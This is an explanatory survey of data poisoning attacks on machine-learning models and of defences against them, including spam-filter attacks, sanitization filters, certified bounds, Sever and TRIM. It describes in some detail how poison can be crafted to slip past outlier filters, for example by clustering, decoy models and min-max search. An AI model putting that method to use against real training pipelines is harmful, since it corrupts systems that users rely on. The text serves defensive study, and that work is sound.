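# Testing defences against data poisoning, and choosing fair baselines for new attacks

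## What is data poisoning, and what would it mean for a defence to work?

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model by someone who adds to or alters the data it learns from. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit a large collection of examples, called the training set, so someone who controls some of the examples has some control over the answers. Few organisations can vouch for all their examples. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) note that ordinary computer security keeps outsiders out, whereas dataset builders often let them in, by automatically harvesting anonymous web pages or, in the case of spam filters and chatbots, by taking material straight from users. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that even an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the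 public datasets that developers use to train their models.

Some defences find and delete the bad examples before training. Others change the training itself, so that a few bad examples have less influence on the model. Whether a defence works depends on who is attacking and what counts as success.

### A spam filter that learns from its users

Suppose a company's spam filter learns from 10,000 past e-mails, half of them spam and half legitimate. Employees label each message by pressing a button, and the company retrains the filter from scratch every week. The company also tests the filter on messages held out of training, and the share it gets wrong is called the test error. Anyone who can e-mail the company can add an example to next week's training set.

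Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked a real program of this type, SpamBayes, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). SpamBayes, which then had over 700,000 downloads, gives every word a score between 0 and 1, calculated by dividing the share of spam messages that contain the word by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Suppose "invoice" occurs in 20 of 5,000 spam messages (0.4%) and 200 of 5,000 legitimate ones (4%). Its score is 0.4/4.4, or about 0.09, which is evidence that a message is legitimate. If an outsider then sends 100 junk messages containing "invoice" and the employees correctly mark them as spam, the word occurs in 120 of 5,100 spam messages and its score rises to 0.37. A rarer word's score moves much further. If "subcontractor" occurred in 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones, its score would also start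 at about 0.09, but 100 junk messages containing it would raise the score to 0.83.

SpamBayes smooths these scores and combines the most informative ones into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. To avoid having to guess which words mattered, Nelson and colleagues filled their junk mail with an English dictionary of 98,568 words or, in a more effective version, with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. When messages containing the Usenet words made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

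In the 1960s, the statisticians John Tukey and Peter Huber studied how a few wild observations can spoil an estimate such as an average, and which estimates hold up better. Their outliers were mostly accidents. In a 1993 paper on learning with malicious errors, Michael Kearns and Ming Li assumed an adversary and bounded the error he could cause by controlling a given fraction of the training set. NIST dates the first working attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. The attack on SpamBayes followed in 2008. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes of examples by the widest gap it can find. They took an image of a handwritten digit, gave it the wrong label, and altered its pixels step by step in whatever direction raised the error most. In the runs they illustrate,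 adding one such image to 100 training images raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the error caused by the wrong label alone.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and power

No defence can help if an attacker writes the whole training set, because the attacker then decides what the filter learns. Any claim that a defence works therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 100 papers and sorts attacks in this way, and NIST's classification of poisoning draws on the survey's.

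Poisoning attacks differ first in their goals. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants to raise the model's overall error on ordinary test data. The dictionary attack does this to a spam filter, and a company that keeps losing legitimate mail may switch the filter off and let all the spam in. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends junk mail full of a rival's name, products and employees so that the filter will treat the rival's bid as spam. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the subpopulation attack, which lies between these two. It affects one kind of input, such as all mail about building work, including messages not yet written, and leaves the rest alone. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the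 model to misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. For example, he might use fake accounts to submit spam with an odd phrase in the footer, marked as legitimate, until the filter lets through any message containing that phrase.

Jagielski and colleagues describe all these goals with two sets of inputs: those on which the attacker wants the model to fail, and those on which the attacker wants it to keep working. In an indiscriminate attack, the first set contains every input and the second is empty. In targeted and subpopulation attacks, the second set contains every input that is not in the first. In a backdoor attack, the second set contains every ordinary input, and the first contains those same inputs with the attacker's trigger added. A company that tests its filter on ordinary mail therefore has no reason to notice the backdoor.

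This matters for defence because a general loss of accuracy is hard to hide. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) points out that developers can notice it before they release a model, whereas a backdoored or targeted model may go into service and win people's trust. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls targeted attacks particularly insidious for the same reason. An indiscriminate attacker also has to change the model substantially, while *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) observes that a targeted attacker needs less control over the training set. Subpopulation attacks can also take little poisoned data. By adding 126 images, Jagielski and colleagues raised the error on one subpopulation of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, to 74%, while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same.

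An attacker may know about the training data, the model and its training procedure, the inputs the model will receive in use, and the defence. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows all of these and black-box if he knows little or nothing. Most attacks fall in between. Nelson and colleagues show how knowledge helps an attacker against the spam filter SpamBayes. In SpamBayes, one word's score does not affect another's, and a higher word score never lowers a message's score, so the attacker's best plan is to include every word that the next legitimate message might contain. An attacker who knows only the message's language must send a whole dictionary, while one who knows the message needs to send only its words. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed only 30% of the target's words, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target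 messages.

Papers differ considerably in what they assume the attacker knows. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker the victim's own training data. They admit that this is generally unrealistic but defend it as a worst case, adding that a real attacker could collect similar data and use that instead. The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' paper has only similar data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) also distinguishes attackers who know the test data from those who know only the training data and procedure. It reports that existing attacks without the test data often failed against deep neural networks. Knowledge of the defence also matters, since an adaptive attack, which is designed with that knowledge, is a much harder test than one designed without it.

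An attacker's power is what he can change. He may only be able to add examples, or he may be able to replace genuine ones, which does more harm because it also removes good data. He may control the labels, the content (which researchers call the features), or both. If he changes only labels, the attack is a label-flip attack. If every altered example still has a correct label, it is a clean-label attack. The dictionary attack is clean-label because its junk mail really is spam, and Nelson and colleagues also did not let their attacker choose e-mail headers freely. In a backdoor attack, the attacker must also be able to add the trigger to the input when the model is used.

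The usual measure of an attacker's power is the poison fraction, ε, which is the share of the training set that he controls. If he adds m examples to n genuine ones, ε = m/(n + m), so 100 junk messages among 10,000 genuine ones give an ε of just under 1%. The formal guarantees for some defences start from a stricter version of this idea. But ε can be misleading because it doesn't reflect how extreme each poisoned example is. Nelson and colleagues point this out about their own attack, in which the Usenet mail was 2% of the messages but held about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. Biggio and colleagues had the same problem with the simplest support vector machine. Its error can keep growing as the poisoned point moves outward, so they had to stop the search when the point got too far from the rest of the data.

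### What to measure

Test error is the natural measure of harm from an indiscriminate attack. For targeted and backdoor attacks, the measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's chosen outcome. For these attacks, accuracy on clean data, the share of untampered inputs that the model gets right, shows how well the model works for everyone else. For a defence that deletes examples, two more measures are the share of the poison it removes and the share of genuine data it removes.

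These can disagree badly. In this invented example, a contractor adds 100 poisoned messages to the company's 10,000 genuine ones to block 20 bids from a rival. Defence A deletes 200 messages and Defence B deletes 2,000.

| | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison removed | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Genuine mail lost | 0% | 1.1% | 19% |
| Test error on ordinary mail | 3% | 3% | 6% |
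| Bids blocked | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Defence A does very well on every row except the last. It found nine-tenths of the poison with almost no side effects, but the ten messages it missed were enough for the attack to succeed. Defence B stopped the contractor, but it doubled the filter's mistakes on everyone's mail, and it would probably do similar harm in a week without an attack. The 1,900 genuine messages it deleted are also unlikely to be a random sample. If it deletes whatever looks unusual, the filter may start misclassifying mail from the company's few customers who write in Portuguese. The filter might have blocked the single bid even without an attack, so a careful test would also report how often that happens.

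Nelson and colleagues found cases of both kinds. One of their defences reset the filter's thresholds from the data. They hoped that poison which raised all the scores together would leave their order intact. With this defence, the dictionary attack no longer sent any legitimate messages to the spam folder. But the filter largely stopped catching spam, marking almost all of it "unsure" even when the attacker held only 1% of the training set.

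Their other defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests messages one at a time. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains it again with the suspect message added, and compares the mistakes each version makes on 50 other messages, averaged over five trials. Adding a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam message never reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught every dictionary message and flagged nothing else. This was a small preliminary experiment, as the paper states. RONI failed altogether against junk mail aimed at one future message, because such poison may not visibly worsen the filter's classification of existing mail.

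Defence gain summarises a defence's effect in a single number, the percentage by which it lowers a poisoned model's error. A defence that reduces the error from 12% to 9% has a gain of 25%, and one that raises it from 12% to 15% has a gain of −25%. This measure is useful for indiscriminate attacks, but it would be useless for the contractor's attack, which hardly changed ordinary test error.

### The two jobs of a baseline

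Researchers judge most results by comparison with an existing defence, called the baseline defence. A new attack has to get past the baseline, while a new defence has to do better than the baseline against the same attacker. A weak baseline therefore makes an ordinary attack look strong and an ordinary defence look like progress.

A fair choice of defence therefore depends on whether it serves as a competitor or an obstacle. A competitor should be about the best defence that was available for the purpose. An obstacle should have had a real chance of stopping the attack in question, which depends as much on the threat model as on the defence's quality. RONI would be a demanding competitor for any new defence against dictionary attacks, since it caught them all in its one small trial. It is nearly worthless as an obstacle to a targeted attack, because it checks for damage where such an attack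 does little. Getting past RONI with a targeted attack shows that RONI does not cover that kind of attack, but shows very little about the attack's strength.

Jagielski and colleagues' experiments raise the same issue in a less extreme form. They ran their subpopulation attacks against TRIM and Sever, two defences built for indiscriminate attacks, and against two built for backdoors, and they reported the limitations of each. This is good evidence that the older defences don't fully protect against subpopulation attacks, but it cannot show that a defence designed for those attacks would fail too. Jagielski and colleagues offer a proof of that stronger claim, but it covers only models that decide from nearby examples.

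Some attacks have no suitable defence to test them against. In their 2022 survey of which defences match which attacks, Cinà and colleagues counted around fifty defences tested against backdoors triggered by a simple patch, but none for indiscriminate clean-label attacks with mathematically optimised poison. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) also complained, in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, that researchers had not tested even attacks with the same aim in consistent settings, and found that the results were highly sensitive to the set-up. A baseline's published score is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning it on the same data and against the same attacker.

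## Why do one-pass filters fail against a determined attacker?

The simplest defence against poisoning is a one-pass filter, which deletes unusual examples and trains the model once on the rest. The filter computes a summary of the whole training set, such as the average example in each class, scores every example against that summary, and deletes the biggest outliers in each class. The reasoning is that poison resembling genuine data should do little harm, so a damaging attack has to use examples that stand out. These filters work well on accidental errors, which occur independently of each other, but much less well against an attacker who designs all the examples together to get past the filter.

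### Five outlier scores

Each example is a list of numbers, x, with a label, y. For an e-mail, the numbers might be how often each word occurs. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (first released in 2018, published in a journal in 2021) tests five filters that together cover the usual approaches. In the table, μ_y is the centre of class y (the average of all examples with that label), and μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres of the two classes.

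| Filter | Outlier score | A high score means that the example is |
|---|---|---|
| L2, or sphere | ‖x − μ_y‖, the distance from the class centre | far from its class in any direction |
| Slab | the absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y) | far from its class centre along the line joining the two centres |
| Loss | the penalty for (x, y) under a model trained on all the data | hard for the model to fit |
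| SVD | the length of the part of x outside the main subspace | an unusual combination of features |
| Nearest neighbours | the distance to the fifth-nearest example | isolated |

Suppose a spam filter counts only the words "invoice" and "prize". The average legitimate message contains "invoice" four times and "prize" never, and the average spam message is the reverse. Two messages marked as spam each contain "invoice" three times, but the first contains "prize" seven times and the second contains it once. Both are 4.2 from the spam centre, so they get the same L2 score. Their slab scores differ: the first scores 0 and the second scores 24, because the second lies three-quarters of the way from the spam centre to the legitimate centre. The second message looks like legitimate mail with the wrong label, which is the kind of example that misleads a model most.

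The loss filter resembles the slab filter, except that it finds the relevant direction by training a model. The singular value decomposition (SVD) filter relies on features that vary together, as "invoice" and "payment" do. Because of this, most examples lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are words, and the filter measures each example's distance from that subspace.

### A limit on what any attacker can do

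Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore looked for a limit on the harm that any attacker could do. They studied the sphere and slab filters together, starting with an "oracle" version that the attacker cannot influence because it uses the true class centres. Real defenders have to estimate those centres, and if the oracle fails, a filter that relies on estimates is unlikely to work.

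The limit concerns loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Their model was a support vector machine, whose loss on one example is max(0, 1 − yθ·x), where θ is the model's list of weights and y is +1 or −1. The loss is zero for a comfortably correct answer and at least 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is never below the error rate. For any model θ, they calculate

U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + ε × the highest loss at any point the filter allows.

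Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.04, and no point that passes the filter can give it a loss above 0.2. If ε is 0.3, U is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so whatever poison the attacker adds, the trained model's total loss cannot exceed 0.10. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed 0.10, and it gets at most 10% of the clean examples wrong. In both papers, ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, so when ε is 0.3, poison makes up about 23% of the final training set.

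The algorithm finds the lowest limit by repeatedly picking the allowed point that the current model fits worst and adjusting the model to fit it better. The points it picks also form a real attack. Against a fixed filter, the damage from this attack approaches the limit as the dataset grows, which shows the limit isn't needlessly high.

The limit on test error is approximate because it assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, and that filtering out some genuine examples hardly changes the model. It also requires a loss with no local minima worse than the global minimum, which excludes neural networks. Because the calculation needs clean data, it can help in designing defences but can't provide a guarantee for a deployed system.

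The oracle filter, which uses the true class centres, worked well on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish). Even with 30% poison, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error on either above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, just 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to the label, and the two class centres are close together, so an attacker has many ways to add poison that passes the filter.

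A practical filter must estimate the centres from data that already includes the poison. The attacker can therefore move the region that the filter allows, which weakens both the limit and the defence. Because each poisoned point affects which others will pass, he has to choose them all jointly, and the matching attack is no longer guaranteed to come close to the limit. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets. With 30%, their attack raised the error to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. The poison moved a class centre sideways, which rotated the line joining the centres and let the attacker place points far outside the original slab.

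### Poison that looks normal

An attacker with 30% poison is unusually powerful. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the same three researchers limited the attacker to 3% and asked whether he could still get past all five filters. They grouped the filters by whether a few points can sway them.

The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to evade. If the attacker submits a handful of almost identical examples, each has close neighbours, so none looks isolated, however far the group is from everything else. A tight cluster also helps against the SVD filter, because it pulls the main subspace towards itself. It helps against the loss filter because a model that fits one copy fits them all, so fitting them reduces the total training loss more than fitting a single example would.

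Clustering the poisoned examples need not weaken the attack, and this can be proved for a support vector machine. Every training example pulls on the model's weights, and training stops where the pulls balance. The attacker can replace his poisoned examples in one class with copies of a suitable average and leave the total pull unchanged. If the filter accepts every point between any two points it accepts, it also accepts the average. The attacker can therefore use just two distinct points, one in each class, to produce any model he could produce with many, without adding more poison. The same is true of logistic regression. The proof assumes a fixed filter, but in practice the poison shifts the filter a little. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could avoid this by adding a little random noise to the copies.

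The L2 and slab filters are harder to shift with poisoned data, because 3% poison barely moves a class centre. But this also lets the attacker predict almost exactly which points the filters will allow. The attacker can compute the permitted region from clean data and search it for the most harmful points. When the attack recomputed the region as the poison changed, the error rose by only a few more percentage points.

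### Three ways to find the poison

This search is difficult because the harm depends on the model the defender will train, and that model changes whenever the attacker moves the poisoned points. An exact solution is infeasible, so the researchers developed three approximations.

The influence attack improves the poisoned points step by step. It estimates how moving a point slightly would change the trained weights, and therefore the test loss, without retraining the model for each move. The gradient of the test loss with respect to a poisoned point x̃ is −gᵀH⁻¹(∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x̃), where g is the gradient of the test loss with respect to the weights, H is the Hessian of the training loss, and the last term is how the point's own loss gradient with respect to the weights changes as the point moves. The attack moves the point in the direction that raises the test loss and, if the point leaves the permitted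 region, returns it to the nearest permitted position. The attack is slow and can get stuck at a mediocre solution.

The KKT attack starts by choosing a decoy, a bad model that the attacker wants the defender to learn. The attacker makes one by adding mislabelled test examples to the clean data and training on the mixture. The resulting model does badly on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. He then looks for poison that will lead the defender's training to the decoy. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which must hold at the solution of an optimisation problem, here require all the gradients on the weights to cancel. The clean data's gradient at the decoy is known, so the attacker only needs permitted points whose gradient is equal and opposite. He doesn't have to retrain the model each time he changes the poison, so he can try many decoys and keep the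 best. He can also require the poison to have a low loss under the decoy, so that it passes the loss filter if the defender's model ends up near the decoy.

The min-max attack builds on the attack that came with the 2017 limit. It uses loss on the whole training set as a stand-in for test loss, so the attacker tries to raise the same quantity that the defender tries to lower. That turns the search into a two-player game, which is much easier to solve. The original version often chose points that the model could not fit, and the loss filter removed them, holding the error on a spam dataset to 10%. The new version also requires the poison to have a low loss under a decoy.

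For text, the calculations produce fractional word counts, which have to be rounded because an e-mail can't contain "invoice" 0.3 times. Random rounding spreads out clustered points and can push some outside the L2 limit, so the researchers submitted each rounded example two or three times and controlled the expected distance after rounding.

### What happened to the filters

The researchers tested the attacks on IMDB and on the Enron dataset, with 4,137 training e-mails and about 5,100 different words. The attacker added 3% poison, and each filter computed its scores from the combined data and deleted 5% of each class. They ran the five filters separately, because a real attacker might not know which one the defender would use, and judged each attack by the filter that stopped it best, so an attack succeeded only if every filter failed.

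| Attack | Enron error | Enron error, test data unknown | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | IMDB error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | | | 11.9% |
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes | too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

The filters did stop older attacks. When the researchers removed the clustering and the improved rounding from the influence attack, the loss and SVD filters kept the error on Enron to about 11%. Attacks that only flipped labels also did much less damage than the new ones.

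Only some of the five filters limited the influence attack. The L2 filter was essential because it limits how far out a poisoned point can lie, and the slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points. Removing the SVD and nearest-neighbour filters would not have made the attack any more effective, so beating all five is less impressive than it sounds.

The 5% quota can also be too small to remove all the poison. On Enron, the attacker adds 124 e-mails and the filter deletes about 213 in total, but only about 30% of the e-mails are spam. If the attacker labels all 124 as spam, the filter can delete only about 68 e-mails from that class, so even a perfect ranking would leave nearly half the poison in place. The KKT attack tried such one-sided splits, among others. A defender who deleted more might have done better, but would also have deleted more genuine mail.

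The attacks also did not work on every dataset. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and barely affected MNIST-1-7, as expected from the 2017 limits. The researchers suspected that text was more vulnerable because it has more dimensions and its classes are harder to separate, but they did not settle the question.

Extra dimensions can help an attacker. Suppose each genuine example consists of 5,100 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical example is then about √5,100, or 71, from the centre. The attacker adds 3% poison in which every measurement is exactly 1. No single value is unusual, and the distance from the centre is typical too. But genuine examples point in all directions and mostly cancel out, while the poisoned ones all point the same way, so they shift the average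 by about 2, twice the genuine data's standard deviation in that direction. With only one measurement, the same poison would shift the average by 0.03.

For this reason, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* casts doubt on whether better outlier detectors would solve the problem. Even a detector with a perfect model of genuine data would rate each of these poisoned examples as ordinary if it scored them one at a time. The paper describes methods backed by proofs as more promising, and suggests attacking Sever, an iterative defence that did better on the same spam data.

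### When the attacker knows less

These attacks assume that the attacker has the clean training data and the test data, and knows the model, the training procedure and the rules of all five filters. The only thing he doesn't know is which filter the defender will choose. The researchers defend this assumption as a worst case, and they used the Enron dataset to test what happens when the attacker lacks some of this knowledge.

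When the attacker lacked the test data, they used the clean training data instead. As the table shows, this weakened the influence attack the most, because that attack had relied on poison tuned to particular test messages. The min-max attack still raised the error to 19%, more than six times the clean rate. The researchers also expected that an attacker without the training data could use a similar dataset, because the attacks depend on the clean data mainly through an average.

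An attacker may also misjudge the regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits how much any one example can affect the model. When the defender used a tenth of the regularisation that the attacker expected, the influence attack caused less than 10% error under the L2 filter, while the min-max attack still caused 22%. Using more regularisation generally made the damage worse under the L2 filter, because a heavily restricted model can't fit both the poison and the genuine data, so it fits the genuine data less well.

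The attacks were most fragile when the attacker was wrong about how the defender trained the model. In one test the defender went through the data only once instead of training to the optimum, and in another the defender used a different loss function. All three attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage considerably. It scores examples with a trained model, so an attacker who mispredicts that model also mispredicts which examples will pass. This is a real weakness by the paper's own standard, which requires an attack to defeat every filter. The paper advises attackers to leave a wider safety margin against the loss filter.

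Defenders can also stop the attacker from influencing the filter. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied filters computed from an initial clean dataset that the attacker cannot alter. Their model learns online, updating its weights after each new example. An attacker can steer such a model by repeatedly submitting examples that point from its current weights towards the weights he wants. A filter that only limits the size of each example always allows this. The slab filter, the most effective in their experiments, can prevent it, in some cases while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The clustered attack from 2018 did poorly because it does not account for the order in which the model receives examples.

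Wang and colleagues' results are encouraging for the slab filter, but their attacker had the difficult goal of producing the exact reverse of the clean model. Their proofs show when he cannot reach that goal, but do not rule out lesser harm. They also used a version of IMDB with only 100 features. On the full vocabulary, 3% poison nearly doubled the error even when the filter used the true class centres.

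## How does iterative outlier removal work?

Iterative outlier removal filters the training data repeatedly, unlike a one-pass filter. The defender trains a model on all the data, deletes the points that look most harmful under that model, and retrains on the rest, usually repeating this several times. The methods below differ in how they score outliers: Sever gives high scores to points that pull the model in the same direction, while TRIM and iterative trimmed loss minimisation give high scores to points that the model fits badly.

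Sever builds on the solution to a simpler problem in statistics, estimating an average when some of the data is false.

### Estimating an average from poisoned data

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 points, each a list of 10,000 independent measurements with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An attacker controls 5% of the points and shifts each by 10 in the same direction. This moves the average of the whole dataset by 0.5.

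Distance from the centre again does little to distinguish poisoned points from genuine ones. A genuine point is about 100 away, typically varying by 0.7 in either direction, and a poisoned one is about √(10,000 + 10²), or 100.5, away. Deleting the farthest 5% of the points would remove only about one in seven of the poisoned points.

The attack shows up much more clearly in the variance along the direction of the shift. This variance would be 1 without the attack, and the poison raises it to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75. In a sample of this size, chance alone produces a variance of about 1.7 in some direction, but nothing close to 5.75. The defender doesn't need to know the direction beforehand, because a computer can quickly find it as the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix (the table of how the measurements vary together). The defender then measures how far each point lies from the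 average along that direction and squares that distance. The squared distances average about 91 for poisoned points and 1.25 for genuine ones, so a cut-off at 25 would remove almost all the poisoned points and almost no genuine ones.

An attacker can't easily avoid this, because shifting a share ε of the points by δ moves the average by s = εδ and raises the variance along the shift by ε(1 − ε)δ², which equals s²(1 − ε)/ε. With 5% poison, moving the average by 0.5 adds 4.75 to the variance, whether the data has ten dimensions or 10,000. So if no direction has an unusually high variance, the poison can't have moved the average far, and the defender can stop deleting points.

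Simpler remedies don't work as well, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. The median resists poison when there is only one measurement. With many measurements, taking the median of each separately leaves a small error in every one, and these errors add up. In the earlier example, where the attacker set all 5,100 measurements to 1 in 3% of the points, the average moved by about 2, while the medians would move by about 2.7. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, has a similar weakness when all the poison lies in one direction. The Tukey median protects every direction at once, but computing it takes impractically long in high dimensions.

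*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced the first efficient methods whose error depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned and not on the number of dimensions. One of them, the filter, repeats the calculation above. It finds the direction of greatest variance, stops if that variance is below a threshold, and otherwise deletes the points that lie too far out along that direction and starts again.

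The cut-off depends on what the defender can assume about the genuine data. If extreme values are as rare as in a bell curve, the filter looks for a distance beyond which there are far more points than expected. If the defender knows only that the genuine variance is limited, the filter draws the cut-off at random so that a point's chance of deletion is proportional to its squared distance. In the example, the squared distances add up to about 456,000 for the poison and 119,000 for the genuine data, so a round deletes nearly four poisoned points for every genuine one on average. A single round can still delete many genuine points.

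Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) had to adjust the theory to make the filter useful. They report in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that a naive version often deleted nothing because its thresholds were too cautious. They measured distances from the median along the chosen direction, since poison may have moved the average, and adjusted the cut-off by trial and error until the filter deleted between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many points as they expected to be poisoned.

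They then tested the filter on artificial data with 10% noise and between 100 and 400 dimensions. The errors of the plain average, the geometric median and simple pruning all grew with the number of dimensions. The filter's error was almost the same as that of an average taken over only the genuine points. But the researchers chose the noise distributions in advance, so they did not test the filter against an attacker who adapts to it.

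Their test on real data shows a drawback of the method. Earlier researchers had found that the two main directions of variation in the genes of 1,387 Europeans reproduce a rough map of Europe. Adding noise destroyed the map, and the filter mostly restored it, but it also removed genuine data points for people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset had only four people from Turkey, and a small genuine group can look much like a small group of poisoned points.

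### How Sever applies this to a trained model

Each training example has a loss gradient, which shows how the example's loss would change if the model's weights changed slightly. Training normally stops where these gradients average to zero. Poison changes the trained model by changing that average, so the defender can look for poison among the gradients.

Suppose the poison share is ε and the genuine examples have an average gradient of g at the poisoned model. The gradients of all the examples must sum to zero, so the poisoned examples must have an average gradient of −g(1 − ε)/ε (ignoring any penalty on large weights). With 5% poison, that is 19 times as large as g and in the opposite direction. An attacker who wants a model far from the one the genuine data would produce therefore needs poison with large gradients that point in the same direction as one another.

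Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, first considered filtering the gradients at every training step. They found that few of these filtering rounds deleted anything, and that each round took longer than a training step. Sever therefore waits until training has finished. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on the current data in the usual way.
2. Calculate each example's loss gradient at the trained weights.
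3. Subtract the average gradient from each one.
4. Put the results in a matrix with one row per example, and find its top right singular vector, v. This is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
5. Give each example the score τ = ((its gradient − the average gradient) · v)².
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores and go back to step 1.

In linear regression, an example's gradient is the model's prediction error multiplied by the example's features. For a support vector machine, the gradient is zero if the model classifies the example correctly by a large enough margin, because the loss is then zero. Otherwise, the gradient is the example's features, with a sign that depends on the label. Sever is easy to add to an existing system because the defender can leave the training procedure unchanged.

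The researchers analysed one version of Sever and tested another. The version they analysed picks a random cut-off, as the filter for averages does, and stops when the total of the scores falls below a threshold. They proved that its error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, under certain conditions on the genuine gradients. The version they tested is simpler. It deletes a fixed share of the data in each round and stops after a fixed number of rounds. It worked well in their experiments, but the proof doesn't cover it. The first version needs a limit on how much genuine gradients vary, while the second needs an estimate of how much poison there is.

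### TRIM and iterative trimmed loss

TRIM uses a simpler score, the size of the model's error on each point. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Manipulating Machine Learning* for linear regression, where the model predicts a number such as a price. The defender must specify n, the number of genuine points. TRIM fits a model to n points chosen at random, calculates that model's error on every point in the dataset, and keeps the n points with the smallest errors. It then fits a new model to those points and repeats until the total loss stops falling. A point that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next, whereas Sever deletes points permanently.

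The loss falls in every round until the process ends, and there are finitely many ways to choose n points, so TRIM must eventually stop. In the experiments it took at most a few dozen rounds. But it may stop at a local minimum, where another round wouldn't improve the result even though a better choice of points exists. The paper's proof of accuracy applies only to the best possible choice, which TRIM may not find. If the number of poisoned points is 20% of the number of genuine ones, a model fitted to the best choice has a squared error at most 1.25 times the clean model's loss on at least 80% of the genuine data.

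Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on loan interest rates, house prices and doses of the blood-thinning drug warfarin, with poison making up as much as 20% of the training data. In one test with no defence, 20% poison changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half the patients. On the house prices, the best attack multiplied the squared error of one kind of regression by 60. Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors, more than tripled that poisoned error, and RONI, the defence first tried on spam filters, raised it by 18%. RANSAC, which trains models on random subsets of the data and looks for one that fits most of it, reduced the error to 4.7 times its clean value. TRIM brought the error to within 1% of its clean value on all three datasets.

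These conditions suited TRIM. The researchers had optimised the attacks against regression with no defence, and most of the strongest attacks started from ordinary features paired with a response at one end of the permitted range. A roughly correct model makes large errors on such points, and TRIM removes points with large errors. The experiments show that TRIM stops strong attacks designed without it in mind, but they do not show what an attacker who expected it could do.

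TRIM also depends on a good estimate of the amount of poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tried estimates from 0% to 10% on each poisoned dataset. The error rose when the estimate was too low, because some poison stayed in, and also when it was too high, because TRIM deleted genuine data that could contain information the model needed.

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, extended the same idea to neural networks. Their method trains a model, keeps a chosen fraction of the examples, those with the lowest loss, retrains on them, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. A large network can eventually fit every example, including the bad ones, and the loss then no longer separates bad examples from clean ones. But they found that networks learn clean examples sooner,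 so in the early rounds they stopped training before the network had learned the bad examples and scored the examples at that point.

One of their experiments shows how much the repetition matters. They took a small sample of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave 40% of the examples wrong labels. Within each class, every mislabelled example got the same wrong label.

| Method | Accuracy on test images |
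|---|---|
| No defence | 66.7% |
| Deleting points far from their class centre | 70.3% |
| Iterative trimmed loss, one round | 74.3% |
| Iterative trimmed loss, five rounds | 85.0% |
| Training only on correctly labelled data | 92.4% |

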